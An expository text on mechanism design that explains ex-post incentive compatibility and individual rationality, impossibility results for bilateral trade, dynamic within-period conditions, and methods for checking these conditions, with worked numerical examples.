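The first inequality follows from EPIC, since she does at least as well by telling the truth as by claiming to be the lowest type. The second holds because the outcome meant for the lowest type is worth at least as much to her as to that type. If the lowest type's payoff is non-negative at every θ_-i, so is every other type's, and the mechanism is EPIR. In the ordinary second-price auction, a bidder with a value of 0 pays nothing, whatever her rival reports. With the added charge, she breaks even on average but loses whenever her rival reports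 more than 5, so checking only her average payoff would not reveal that EPIR fails.

A seller may be able to replace an interim guarantee with an ex post one without losing revenue. Suppose two bidders both value an object at the higher of their two signals, the signals are independent and uniform between 0 and 10, and the seller has to sell. He can pick a bidder by coin toss and charge her 5, which is what a bidder with a signal of 0 expects the object to be worth. But a bidder with a signal of 2 would pay 5 for an object worth 2 if her rival's signal was 1. If the seller instead charges the chosen bidder her rival's signal, he still earns 5 on average, and she never pays more than the object is worth. Goyal and Narayanan prove that this second mechanism earns as much as any EPIC and EPIR mechanism that always sells.

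When types are correlated, requiring EPIR can reduce the seller's revenue. Suppose each bidder's private value is 10 or 4, both equally likely, with an 80% chance that the two values are the same. In a second-price auction, a bidder gains only if her value is 10 and her rival's is 4, so the high type expects to gain 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and the low type expects nothing. Now let each bidder also pay 1.6 if her rival reports 10 and receive 0.4 if he reports 4. The high type expects to lose 1.2 from these extra payments and the low type expects to break even, because they hold different beliefs about the rival. Both types now expect a total gain of zero, the auction is still EPIC, and the seller collects the full value of the object on average. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller can do this quite generally when types are correlated. The scheme violates EPIR here because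 a bidder with a value of 4 loses 1.6 whenever her rival's value is 10.

### When staying out is not worth zero

An agent who leaves may still be affected by what the others decide. Suppose an airport would bring two towns a combined benefit of 8 and do 3 worth of noise harm to a third. The VCG mechanism builds it. The third town's report does not change the decision, so the town pays nothing and ends up with −3. If it had stayed out, the others would have built the airport anyway, so its outside option is also −3 and EPIR holds. If the town had a veto, its outside option would be 0 and EPIR would fail.

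VCG always passes this test when the others can choose from the same outcomes without agent i as with her. Let a′ be the outcome they would choose without her. Her VCG payoff is her marginal contribution, which is the largest total value with her present minus the others' total value at a′. Since a′ is also available when she is present, the largest total is at least v_i(a′, θ_i) plus the others' total at a′. Her payoff is therefore at least v_i(a′, θ_i), which is what she would get by leaving.

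It is harder to raise money from agents who would benefit from the others' decision without taking part. Suppose a bridge is worth 6 to a town, and its neighbours would build the bridge without its help. If they could not keep the town's residents from crossing, the town's outside option is 6, and EPIR rules out charging the town anything. If they could close the bridge to outsiders, EPIR would allow a charge of up to 6.

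An agent's outside option can also rise with his type, and then the lowest type may not be the critical one. Galavotti, Muto and Oyama (2008), in *On Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Ex Post Individual Rationality*, study partners who own equal shares of a business and want to give it to whoever values it most. A partner who refuses keeps his share, so with two partners his outside option is half of what the business is worth to him.

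Suppose the two partners' values for the whole business are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, in millions of dollars, and let H be the higher report and L the lower. Under one rule, the higher bidder pays the other (H² − L²)/2. This rule is truthful on average and interim individually rational, but it violates ex-post individual rationality when the values are close. With values of $610,000 and $600,000, the loser gives up a half worth $300,000 to him and receives about $6,000. Galavotti and colleagues use a different payment, which in this case is [H − (H² − L²)/2]/2, so the loser receives about $302,000. The implied price for the whole business always lies between L and H, so neither partner regrets taking part, although the rule is still truthful only on average.

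### Lying and then leaving

EPIR concerns agents who have reported truthfully. An actual right to quit also covers agents who have lied, which can give agents a reason to lie. Suppose that a partner in the last example values the business at $200,000. He expects about $186,700 if he reports truthfully, but only $181,700 if he reports $300,000 and must accept the result. Now suppose he can quit after seeing the result and keep his half, which is worth $100,000 to him. Exaggerating raises the price when the other partner buys him out, and quitting saves him from overpaying when he wins. He now expects about $192,200 from lying, so he is better off lying even though the rule was truthful and EPIR without the right to quit.

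Galavotti and colleagues therefore strengthen the truthfulness condition to account for the option to quit. With uniformly distributed types, their rule satisfies this stronger condition only if a one-unit rise in one partner's type lowers the other's value by at least half a unit.

EPIC and EPIR together solve this problem without any such requirement. If an agent can lie, see the result and then take her outside option, the most she can get at profile θ is the larger of U_i(r_i, θ_-i; θ) and w_i(θ). EPIC ensures that the first is at most U_i(θ), and EPIR ensures the same for the second, so she cannot gain by lying, leaving or combining the two.

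Ensuring that no party wants to veto the outcome can make efficiency impossible. Compte and Jehiel's *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design* considers parties who divide a sum of known size, each with a private outside option and a right of veto. If nobody can subsidise them afterwards, some inefficiency is inevitable, however their outside options are correlated.

### Efficiency, participation and a balanced budget

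Trade between one seller and one buyer shows that the two ex post conditions can require an outside subsidy. Suppose the seller's value is 0.2, the buyer's is 0.8, and an EPIC and EPIR mechanism trades whenever the buyer's value is higher. A buyer with a value of 0.21 would also get the object from this seller, and by EPIR she would pay at most 0.21. The buyer with a value of 0.8 cannot pay more than that, or she would report 0.21. The same is true of every report above 0.2, so she pays at most 0.2. By the same reasoning on the seller's side, the seller receives at least 0.8. Someone else must supply the difference of at least 0.6, which is the entire gain from the trade. Hartline (2026) notes in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* that 0.2 for the buyer and 0.8 for the seller are also the VCG prices.

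If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected subsidy is 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that it cannot be smaller even if truthfulness and participation have to hold only at the interim stage. When trade is efficient, buyers must on average expect 1/6 more than a buyer with a value of 0, or they would imitate buyers with lower values. Sellers must likewise expect on average 1/6 more than a seller with a value of 1. These gains add up to 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 in expectation. With a balanced budget, a buyer with a value of 0 and a seller with a value of 1 must therefore expect to lose 1/6 between them. In the rule at the start of this section, each lost 1/12.

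For other distributions, the smallest subsidy is the integral of (1 − F_b(t))F_s(t), where F_s and F_b are the cumulative distributions of the seller's and the buyer's values. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that their ranges overlap, and that every value in each range is possible. It can fail without the last assumption. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 gives efficient trade with no subsidy and satisfies both ex post conditions.

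The conflict also depends on who owns the object at the start. For a partnership in which each side owns half, Galavotti and colleagues obtain efficiency, a balanced budget and EPIR for any common distribution of private values. However, truth-telling is optimal only on average over the other side's values.

When one side owns everything and there is no subsidy, some worthwhile trades must be given up. For uniform values, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the largest expected gains come from trading only when the buyer's value b exceeds the seller's value s by at least 1/4, at a price of (s + b + 0.5)/3. This price always lies between the two values, so the mechanism is EPIR as well as interim rational. It is not EPIC, because when s = 0.2 and b = 0.8 the price is 0.5, but a seller who knew the buyer's value could report 0.5 and get 0.6. In this example, strengthening the participation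 condition from interim to ex post does not by itself reduce the expected gains, and any further loss comes from requiring EPIC.

### Why only posted prices remain

Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, found that posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms for two traders that satisfy ex-post incentive compatibility and ex-post individual rationality when the buyer's payment goes entirely to the seller. The mechanism sets a price in advance, and the object changes hands if both traders accept it.

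The proof is short for mechanisms without lotteries. When there is no trade, no money can change hands, because whoever paid would have done better by staying out. Suppose a seller with value s trades with a buyer with value b at price p. A seller with a lower value must also trade with this buyer at p, or he would report s. A buyer with a higher value must trade with this seller at p for the same reason. If trade also occurs at a second pair of values, it must occur between a seller with the lower of the two seller values and a buyer with the higher of the two buyer values. The price in that trade must equal the price at each of the two original pairs, so there is only one price. Any seller who values the object at less than p must also trade with any buyer who values it at more than p, because otherwise one of them could gain by imitating a type that trades.

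With uniform values, a posted price of p leads to trade with probability p(1 − p), and the average gain from a trade is 1/2. Expected gains are highest at a price of 0.5, where they equal 1/8.

| Mechanism, uniform values | Trades when | Expected gains from trade | EPIC | EPIR | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | b > s | 0.167 | Yes | Yes | Expected deficit of 0.167 |
| Payment of 1/4 + (b² − s²)/2 | b > s | 0.167 | No | No | Balanced |
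| Myerson and Satterthwaite's best | b ≥ s + 0.25 | 0.141 | No | Yes | Balanced |
| Posted price of 0.5 | s ≤ 0.5 ≤ b | 0.125 | Yes | Yes | Balanced |

Hagerty and Rogerson's formal results cover mechanisms without lotteries and, among those with lotteries, some smooth or step-shaped rules. Čopič and Ponsatí removed these restrictions, showing that every mechanism that meets the three requirements gives the traders the same payoffs as a price drawn from a fixed lottery. This holds even for some mechanisms in which the price depends on the reports. Suppose the traders report s and b, with b above s, and trade with probability b − s at the midpoint of the two. Their expected payoffs are the same as with a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, because that price falls between s and b with probability b − s and, when it does, its average is the midpoint.

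*Multidimensional bargaining and posted prices* shows that posted prices remain the only deterministic possibility when the traders bargain over several goods. Hagerty and Rogerson also conjectured that posted prices might be the only possibility with more than two traders. *Robust double auction mechanisms* (2021) refutes this, though the price still cannot depend on the traders' values. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (2025) constructs a case with interdependent values in which the two ex-post conditions permit no trade, while a mechanism that meets the Bayesian and interim conditions comes close to full efficiency.

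### How much posted prices lose

In the uniform case, the posted price secures three quarters of the possible gains. A single price does much worse when worthwhile trades occur at many different values. If the seller's and buyer's values are equally likely to be 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 18 and 19, any price allows at most one of the ten possible trades. The values in this example are correlated, but Hartline reviews results showing that even the best price secures an arbitrarily small share of the gains for some independent distributions. If the buyer's median value is higher than the seller's, any price between the two medians secures at least half of the gains.

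If truthfulness and participation need to hold only at the interim stage, the best mechanism without a deficit always achieves at least half of the gains from trade, according to a 2026 result in Hartline's review. A simple budget-balanced procedure, in which a coin toss decides which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, achieves at least 37%. The procedure is ex-post individually rational because the other trader can refuse and the proposer never has to make an offer that would lose money. But the best offer depends on what the proposer believes about the other trader, so the procedure is not EPIC.

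Without lotteries, allowing the mechanism to keep some of the buyer's payment does not help. Suppose that a mechanism trades when the seller's and buyer's values are 0 and 1, and also when they are 2 and 3. It must then trade when they are 0 and 3. In that case the buyer would pay at most 1, because she could claim a value of 1, and the seller would receive at least 2, because he could claim a value of 2, so the mechanism would run a deficit of at least 1.

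A lottery can remove this deficit if the seller's value can only be 0 or 2 and the buyer's only 1 or 3. Traders with values 0 and 1 trade at a price of 1 with probability 3/4, those with 2 and 3 trade at 2 with the same probability, and those with 0 and 3 always trade at 1.5. A buyer with a value of 3 who faces a seller with a value of 0 gains 1.5 by telling the truth. If she claims a value of 1, she gains 2 with probability 3/4, for the same expected gain of 1.5. Both ex post conditions hold and the budget balances exactly. No lottery over posted prices could give both the pair with values 0 and 1 and the pair with values 2 and 3 a 3/4 chance of trading.

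When intermediate values are also possible, an exactly balanced budget again limits the mechanism to posted prices. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) shows that lotteries of this kind can still work if the mechanism keeps some of the buyer's money at those values. For some distributions, both traders gain many times more than under any posted price, even after subtracting the money they lose to the mechanism, and the ratio has no upper limit. For other distributions, every such mechanism secures only a tiny share of the possible gains, so dropping exact balance does not restore a general guarantee.

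## Within-period conditions when types change over time

Everything so far has concerned a single decision, but many arrangements last longer. Bergemann and Välimäki's survey gives the examples of gym memberships, mobile phone contracts and repeated leases. The participants keep learning what the next period's service is worth to them, so a mechanism has to collect reports repeatedly, and what an agent reports today may affect what she gets and pays later.

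For example, the owner of a machine leases it one week at a time for two weeks. A week with the machine is worth 5 to Ben. Ada has never used it. If it suits her work, a week with it is worth 8 to her, and otherwise nothing. She thinks both cases are equally likely, so the first week is worth 4 to her on average. If she gets the machine in the first week, she finds out whether it suits her, but if Ben gets it, she learns nothing.

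### A decision in every period

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, model such problems as follows. In each period t:

1. Each agent i privately observes her current type, θ_i,t.
2. All agents report at the same time, and r_t is the list of their reports.
3. The mechanism picks an outcome a_t and sets each agent's payment p_i,t.
4. Chance determines each agent's next type, with probabilities that depend on her current type θ_i,t and the outcome a_t.

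Types therefore follow a *Markov process*, meaning that the probabilities of the next type depend only on the current type and outcome. Ada's type in the first week is her belief that the machine has an even chance of suiting her. If she uses the machine, her type in the second week is her knowledge of whether it suits her. Types can also change regardless of what anyone decides, as when a supplier's costs drift from month to month. An agent who has not yet arrived has an inactive type, for which every outcome is worth zero, so the model also covers agents who arrive and leave over time.

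Values are private, and one agent's type affects another's next type only through the outcome. Everyone knows the probabilities with which types change. Agent i's total payoff is

Σ_t δ^t [v_i(a_t, θ_i,t) − p_i,t]

where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a gain of 10 next week is worth 9 today.

When the agents report in period t, they share a *public history* h_t, which lists all earlier reports and outcomes. Agent i's *private history* adds her own true types so far, so she knows whether she has lied, but the other agents and the designer don't. The outcome and the payments can depend only on the public history and the new reports r, so we write them as a(h, r) and p_i(h, r).

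### The truthfulness condition, term by term

Take any period, and let h be the public history and θ the agents' current types. Let C_i(h, r; θ) be agent i's *continuation value*, her expected discounted payoff from the next period on if the agents now report r and everyone is truthful afterwards. A mechanism is *within-period ex-post incentive compatible*, or within-period EPIC, if

v_i(a(h, θ), θ_i) − p_i(h, θ) + δ C_i(h, θ; θ) ≥ v_i(a(h, r_i, θ_-i), θ_i) − p_i(h, r_i, θ_-i) + δ C_i(h, (r_i, θ_-i); θ)

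for every agent i, every period, every history h, every profile θ of current types and every report r_i. Each side consists of the value of today's outcome, minus today's payment, plus the discounted continuation value. As in ordinary EPIC, the others report truthfully, and the inequality must hold whatever their current types are. Only future types enter as an average.

In *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, Yoon (2020) writes out the continuation value period by period and stresses that the probabilities of tomorrow's types depend on today's true types and outcome, but not directly on today's reports. A lie can therefore affect an agent's future in two ways. It can change today's outcome, and through it tomorrow's types, and it enters the public history, on which tomorrow's outcomes and payments may depend.

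Ada's continuation value depends on the others' current types even though values are private. If Ben values the machine highly this week, he will probably value it highly next week too, so Ada can expect to pay more for it then.

Running an EPIC mechanism in each period does not guarantee that the whole sequence is within-period EPIC. Suppose the owner of the machine runs a second-price auction each week, treating each agent's reported expected value for that week as a bid. Each auction would be EPIC on its own. Over two weeks, however, Ada can gain by claiming in the first week that the machine has a 75% chance of suiting her, which makes her bid 6.

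| Ada's first report | Value this week | Payment | Continuation value | Total with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true), a bid of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% (false), a bid of 6 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.35 |

If she is truthful, Ben wins both weeks. If she exaggerates, she pays 5 for a week that is worth 4 to her on average, but she learns whether the machine suits her. If it does, which has probability one half, she wins again in the second week and gains 8 − 5 = 3.

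The weekly auctions don't account for the value of what Ada would learn from using the machine. Giving it to her in the first week, and then to whoever values it more, yields an expected value of 4 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 9.85. Giving it to Ben in both weeks yields 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. The efficient policy therefore gives it to Ada in the first week.

When the number of periods is finite, one can define the condition backward from the last period, as *Optimal Dynamic Auctions are Virtual Welfare Maximizers* (2018) does. The last period has no future, so the condition there is ordinary EPIC after every history. In each earlier period, truthful reporting must be best for an agent who will report truthfully from then on. The inequality covers only a single lie followed by truthful reports, but a standard result on one-period deviations extends it to longer plans of lying.

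### Honesty after a lie

The inequality must hold after every history, including those in which the agent herself has lied. This requirement is stronger than that of an ordinary truthful equilibrium. *Fair Allocation in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2024) points out that the multi-period revelation principle guarantees truthful reports only from agents who have been truthful so far.

In many cases the stronger requirement adds no further restriction. Yoon's *Dynamic mechanism design: An elementary introduction* considers two periods and notes that an agent's second-period payoff depends on her first-period report but not on her first-period type. An agent who falsely reported 4 in the first period therefore faces the same choice in the second as one who truthfully reported 4, if both now have a value of 10. If a type of 4 can turn into a type of 10, a mechanism that makes truthful reporting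 optimal for the agent who told the truth earlier also makes it optimal for the one who lied.

Within-period EPIC requires that an agent who lied in the past still have reason to report truthfully now. This requirement matters when honest agents could never have produced the history. Suppose that everyone's value stays the same forever and the owner charges a fine of 20 for changing a report. Honest agents never pay it. But if Ada's value is 10 and she reported 4 last week, she will repeat the lie to avoid the fine. With Ben's value at 8, the truth would gain her 2 in this week's auction and cost her 20. The fine therefore violates within-period EPIC, because it gives Ada a reason to keep lying.

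For this reason a mechanism may ask for information that seems redundant. In *An Optimal Dynamic Mechanism for Multi-Armed Bandit Processes* (2010), the mechanism asks agents in every round to report again a part of their type that never changes. Bergemann and Välimäki also impose their conditions after all possible histories of reports, including those that have zero probability when everyone is honest. They regard this as in the spirit of ex post conditions, which hold for all possible types, not just likely ones.

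### Participation with a permanent exit

In Bergemann and Välimäki's model, an agent can opt out after any history, but she cannot come back. Her outside option w_i(h, θ) is then what she gets if the designer goes on to choose the policy that is best for the remaining agents. It is zero if she gets nothing from their decisions. A mechanism is *within-period ex-post individually rational*, or within-period EPIR, if

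v_i(a(h, θ), θ_i) − p_i(h, θ) + δ C_i(h, θ; θ) ≥ w_i(h, θ)

for every agent, period, history and profile of current types. The left side is the same as in the truthfulness condition.

Since the payoff from staying includes future periods, an agent may be willing to stay even if she loses money today. If the owner offers Ada the machine for 5 in the first week and holds a second-price auction in the second, she expects to lose 1 in the first week but to gain 0.35 overall. If the machine does not suit her, she can bid 0 in the second week and lose nothing more, so she never has a reason to leave.

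The owner could instead postpone her first payment by a week and charge interest, so that she owes 5/0.9, or about 5.56, in the second week. If she cannot leave, the delay changes nothing, because the discounted cost is the same. But if she can leave without paying, she will, because staying would give her 8 − 5 − 5.56 = −2.56 if the machine suits her and −5.56 if it does not. The timing of payments therefore affects participation even when it does not affect truthfulness.

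How much a mechanism can charge also depends on whether leaving is permanent. Suppose a tenant values a workshop at 10 a week and pays a rent of 8, with no end date and a discount factor of 0.9. Her gain of 2 a week is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 in total. If leaving is permanent, she would accept a one-off charge of up to 20 this week. If she could skip the week and return, skipping would be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 to her, so she would accept a charge of at most 2. Within-period EPIR is therefore enough to keep agents from leaving permanently, but it may not keep them from skipping a period and returning later.

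### Why "periodic"

Bergemann and Välimäki call these conditions *periodic* ex post incentive and participation constraints. "Periodic" means that the conditions are ex post with respect to everything the agents have learned up to the current period, but not with respect to what they learn later. An agent may still regret today's report after receiving new information next month. Susan Athey and Ilya Segal use "within-period" for the same idea, as do the computer scientists Ruggiero Cavallo, David Parkes and Satinder Singh.

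Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2015) explain "ex-post" differently in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*. They abbreviate the condition as "w.p. EPIC", and their inequality covers all current types. But they say they use "ex-post" because an agent acts after observing her own type and value but not the others' types, a stage economists would usually call interim.

A full ex-post condition would be much stronger, because it would also require truth to be best for every possible sequence of future types. In her first week, Ada is right to try the machine at a price of 5, but if it does not suit her, she has paid 5 for nothing. Within-period EPIC averages this loss with the other, equally likely result.

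Interim incentive compatibility is weaker than the within-period condition, because it also averages over the others' current types. Under the within-period condition, truthful reporting is best whatever an agent believes about those types, as in the case of one decision. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) uses a much weaker condition, under which truthful reporting need only be an equilibrium for some system of beliefs.

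Averaging over the future brings back two assumptions that ordinary EPIC does not need. The designer and the agents must know how likely each type is to follow another, since these probabilities determine the continuation values. An agent's attitude to risk also matters again. Ada's gain of 0.35 is the average of a loss of 1 followed by an even chance of gaining 3 or nothing, discounted for the delay, and she would refuse it if she were cautious enough.

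### When agents learn from earlier periods

Truth-telling is sometimes required to be optimal for every current type of the others, even though making it optimal only on average is easier, because agents in a mechanism with many periods learn about one another along the way, and the averages change. Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, illustrate this difficulty with a seller and a buyer.

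The buyer and seller trade in each of two periods. Producing a quantity x costs the seller θ_1 x²/2, where his type θ_1 is drawn uniformly between 1 and 2 and is the same in both periods. Each unit is worth 1 to the buyer in the first period and θ_2 in the second, where θ_2 is a number between 0 and 1 that the buyer learns only after the first trade. The efficient quantities are therefore 1/θ_1 in the first period and θ_2/θ_1 in the second.

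The *expected-externality scheme*, which Kenneth Arrow, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet developed in the 1970s, makes truthful reporting optimal on average. It bases an agent's payment on the average effect of her report on the others, with their types drawn from their usual distribution, whereas VCG uses the actual effect. The money that an agent receives or pays for her own report therefore depends only on that report, so the others can pay or receive it without changing their own incentives, and the budget balances. The balanced but loss-making rule for trade in the last section, with a payment of 1/4 + (b² − s²)/2, belongs to this family.

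Applied to the second period, the scheme charges the buyer the average cost that his report causes the seller. If he reports r, he gets a quantity of r/θ_1, which costs the seller r²/(2θ_1). The average of 1/θ_1 between 1 and 2 is ln 2, or about 0.693, so the buyer pays (ln 2)r²/2. He also pays the seller an amount that depends only on the seller's report, which he cannot affect. Leaving that amount out, his payoff in the second period is

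θ_2 r/θ_1 − (ln 2)r²/2

If he knew only the distribution of θ_1, he would replace 1/θ_1 by its average. His expected payoff would be (ln 2)(θ_2 r − r²/2), which is highest at r = θ_2, so he would tell the truth.

But he does know more. In the first period he received a quantity of 1/θ_1, which tells him the seller's type exactly. With θ_1 known, his payoff is highest at

r = θ_2/(θ_1 ln 2)

or at 1, the highest type he can claim, if the formula gives more than that. When the seller's type is 2, he reports about 0.72 θ_2. When it is 1, he reports about 1.44 θ_2, up to the limit of 1. For a buyer whose true type is 0.6, the results are as follows.

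| Seller's type θ_1 | Buyer's best report | Quantity traded | Efficient quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The buyer pays the same for a given report whatever the seller's type, but the report brings him less when the seller's costs are high. He therefore understates his value to a high-cost seller and overstates it to a low-cost one. Reporting truthfully is best for him only if θ_1 is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. With a seller of type 1, his misreporting loses about a fifth of the possible gains from trade in the second period.

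Charging the buyer the actual cost, r²/(2θ_1), would restore his incentive to report truthfully. His payoff would be (θ_2 r − r²/2)/θ_1, which is highest at r = θ_2 for every θ_1. But if the seller received this payment, he could increase it by claiming a lower cost. Athey and Segal instead have the buyer pay the seller r²/(2θ_1) minus its average over the buyer's possible types. The buyer can't influence the average, so reporting truthfully is still best for him. If he does, the seller's expected payment is zero whatever cost the seller reports, so the seller's incentives are the same as before. The budget still balances.

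In this example only one agent learns something new in each period, so that agent has no uncertainty about the others' current types when it reports, and the corrected scheme is within-period EPIC. When several agents receive information in the same period, the correction still averages over the others' new types, and Athey and Segal's budget-balanced mechanism is only Bayesian incentive compatible. They also construct a mechanism that satisfies the ex post condition for private values, but its budget does not balance.

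### Two auctions in a row

With private values, EPIC and dominance coincide for a single decision if the agents report simultaneously. Over several periods they differ, because later reports can depend on earlier ones.

Two successive second-price auctions show the difference. This time Ada values each of the two objects at 10 and Ben values each at 8, with δ = 0.9, and everyone sees the reports after the first sale. If Ben is truthful, Ada does best by being truthful too. She gains 2 in each auction, for a discounted total of 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. Neither bidder's value depends on who won before, so neither has Ada's earlier reason to pay extra for a trial, and the two auctions together are within-period EPIC.

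Ben could instead bid 8 today, and tomorrow bid 0 if Ada reported less than 5 today and 8 otherwise. If Ada is truthful, she still gets 3.8. If she reports 4 today, she loses the first object but wins the second for nothing, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her. Reporting truthfully is no longer best for her, so it is not a dominant strategy.

Ben's plan does not hurt him. When Ada reports 4, he wins the first object at a price of 4 and gains 4, whereas he would have won nothing if she had been truthful. He also loses nothing by bidding 0 tomorrow, since Ada would outbid him anyway. The two bidders in effect take turns winning, and the seller collects 4 instead of 8 today and nothing instead of 8 tomorrow. Bergemann and Välimäki note in their survey that efficient mechanisms over many periods do not usually make truth a dominant strategy. An agent does not have to guess the others' current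 types, but she still has to trust that they will be honest now and later.

### What agents learn about past reports

So far, every agent has seen all past reports, but a designer could publish less. At a minimum, an agent has to learn her own part of the outcome, such as whether she got the object. Bergemann and Välimäki note that telling an agent less makes it easier to keep her truthful. If she cannot tell two histories apart, truthful reporting only has to be best for her on average across them. If she sees the full record, it has to be best after each history, because she can tailor a lie to each.

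In Athey and Segal's example, the buyer's incentive to lie grows with what he knows about the seller's type. If he learned nothing about it, he would report truthfully under the expected-externality scheme. If he learned only that the type was below 1.5, the average of 1/θ_1 would be about 0.81 instead of 0.69, and he would report 1.17 θ_2, up to the limit of 1. If he learned that it was above 1.5, he would report 0.83 θ_2. Both lies are smaller than the largest ones under full information. But the designer cannot keep the buyer ignorant without giving up first-period efficiency, because the efficient quantity reveals the seller's type.

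Secrecy has the same limit in the two auctions. Even if the seller hid Ada's report and the price until the end, Ben would still know whether he had won the first object. He could bid 0 tomorrow if he won today and 8 if he lost, so Ada would again gain by letting him win today.

Hiding the record can also make participation easier to secure, because an agent who does not know that her prospects have become poor cannot leave for that reason.

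A mechanism that satisfies the within-period conditions does not need this secrecy. Reporting truthfully and staying in the mechanism are best for an agent after every history, so they remain best whatever the agent learns about past reports, whether from the designer or from a leak. Bergemann and Välimäki therefore assume full disclosure when they study efficient mechanisms, which can satisfy these strong conditions. A designer with another goal, such as revenue, may still do better by disclosing less.

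The timing of disclosure within a period can matter too. Nath and colleagues study agents whose values depend on one another's types. In each period, the agents report their types, the mechanism picks an outcome, the agents report what that outcome was worth to them, and the mechanism sets the payments. It does not reveal the reported types before the agents report their values, so an agent cannot use the others' type reports when she chooses what value to report.

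## How to check the conditions in a given mechanism

An analyst can check the ex post conditions before anyone reports, using only the rules of the mechanism and the list of possible types. She supposes that the agents' types are θ, works out what each agent would get from reporting truthfully and from every possible lie, and repeats this for every other θ. If the mechanism meets the conditions, Ada can report truthfully without forming any belief about Ben's current type.

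With n agents and m possible types each, there are m^n profiles, and at every profile each agent has m − 1 possible lies. The analyst therefore has to check

n · m · (m − 1) · m^(n−1)

truthfulness inequalities and n · m^n participation inequalities. For three agents with four types each, this makes 576 and 192. Interim truthfulness requires only n · m · (m − 1) = 36, because it averages over the others' types, but the analyst then has to know what the agents believe.

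*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) merges the two lists by adding an "absent" type that receives nothing and pays nothing. Staying out then counts as one more misreport, so all 768 inequalities have the same form. The list grows quickly when types have several parts. If two bidders have ten possible values for each of two items, each bidder has 100 types and the merged list has 2 million inequalities. A third bidder raises this to 300 million.

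### A small table with one failure

Suppose Ada's value for an object is 7 or 10 and Ben's is 5 or 8. The higher report wins, and the winner pays the midpoint of the two reports. Each row below gives one of the eight truthfulness inequalities.

| Agent and true value | Other's value | Payoff from truth | Payoff from the lie | Is truth best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, 10 | 8 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 | Yes |
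| Ada, 10 | 5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 10 − 6 = 4 | No |
| Ada, 7 | 8 | 0 | 7 − 9 = −2 | Yes |
| Ada, 7 | 5 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 − 7.5 = −0.5 | Yes |
| Ben, 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ben, 8 | 7 | 8 − 7.5 = 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Ben, 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ben, 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 | Yes |

Nobody's payoff is negative when everyone reports truthfully, so the sale is EPIR. It is not EPIC, because when Ben's value is 5, Ada gains 1.5 by reporting 7 instead of her true value of 10. An interim check could miss this, because reporting truthfully is best for Ada on average if she thinks there is at least a 60% chance that Ben's value is 8.

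### Whether any payments would work

Sometimes the analyst has only a rule for choosing outcomes and wants to know whether any payments would make it EPIC. The economist Jean-Charles Rochet published a test in 1987 that avoids trying payments one by one. Hold the others' types fixed, and let

L(s, t) = v_i(a(s), s) − v_i(a(t), s)

be the value that agent i loses, before payments, if her type is s and she claims to be t. L is negative if she prefers the outcome meant for t. Truth is best when p(s) − p(t) ≤ L(s, t) for every s and t.

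If s claims to be t, t claims to be u, and u claims to be s, the payments cancel when we add the three inequalities, so the three losses must add up to at least zero. The same holds for cycles of misreports of any length, and this condition is called *cyclic monotonicity*.

The condition is also sufficient. We can treat L(s, t) as the length of a road from s to t. Let p(s) be the length of the shortest route from s to a fixed type, which exists because no cycle has negative length. One route from s goes to t and then follows the shortest route from there, so p(s) ≤ L(s, t) + p(t), which is the truthfulness inequality.

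Rochet's proof is for private values. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) adapts it to show that the same test characterises ex-post incentive compatibility (EPIC) when values are interdependent.

Checking pairs of types is not always enough. Suppose a clinic assigns Ada a time slot according to her reported type.

| Type | Value of morning | Value of afternoon | Value of evening | Slot assigned |
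|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 | Morning |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | Afternoon |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 | Evening |

Type A would gain 1 by claiming to be B, and B would lose 2 by claiming to be A. The clinic can keep both honest by charging between 1 and 2 more for the afternoon than for the morning. By the same reasoning, the evening must cost at least 1 more than the afternoon, and the morning at least 1 more than the evening, so no prices can meet all three requirements.

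*Interdependent Public Projects* (2022) restates the result that the pair test is enough when there are finitely many outcomes and the possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible valuations is also possible. Ada's three types have gaps between them, so this result does not cover them, but Rochet's test allows for such gaps (*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, 2012).

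Standard shortest-path algorithms find a negative cycle in roughly m³ steps, so the analyst does not have to list the cycles. She runs the algorithm once for each agent and each combination of the others' types, or 48 times for three agents with four types each.

### How participation fixes the remaining constant

For each θ_-i, adding the same constant to all of agent i's payments doesn't affect the truthfulness test, but the participation test limits how large that constant can be. To find the limit, the analyst adds a node for the absent type to the graph. The edge from each type s to this node has length v_i(a(s), s) minus the value of the outside option. No edge leads back, so the new node creates no cycles. The length of the shortest path from each type to the absent type is the largest payment for that type that satisfies both conditions.

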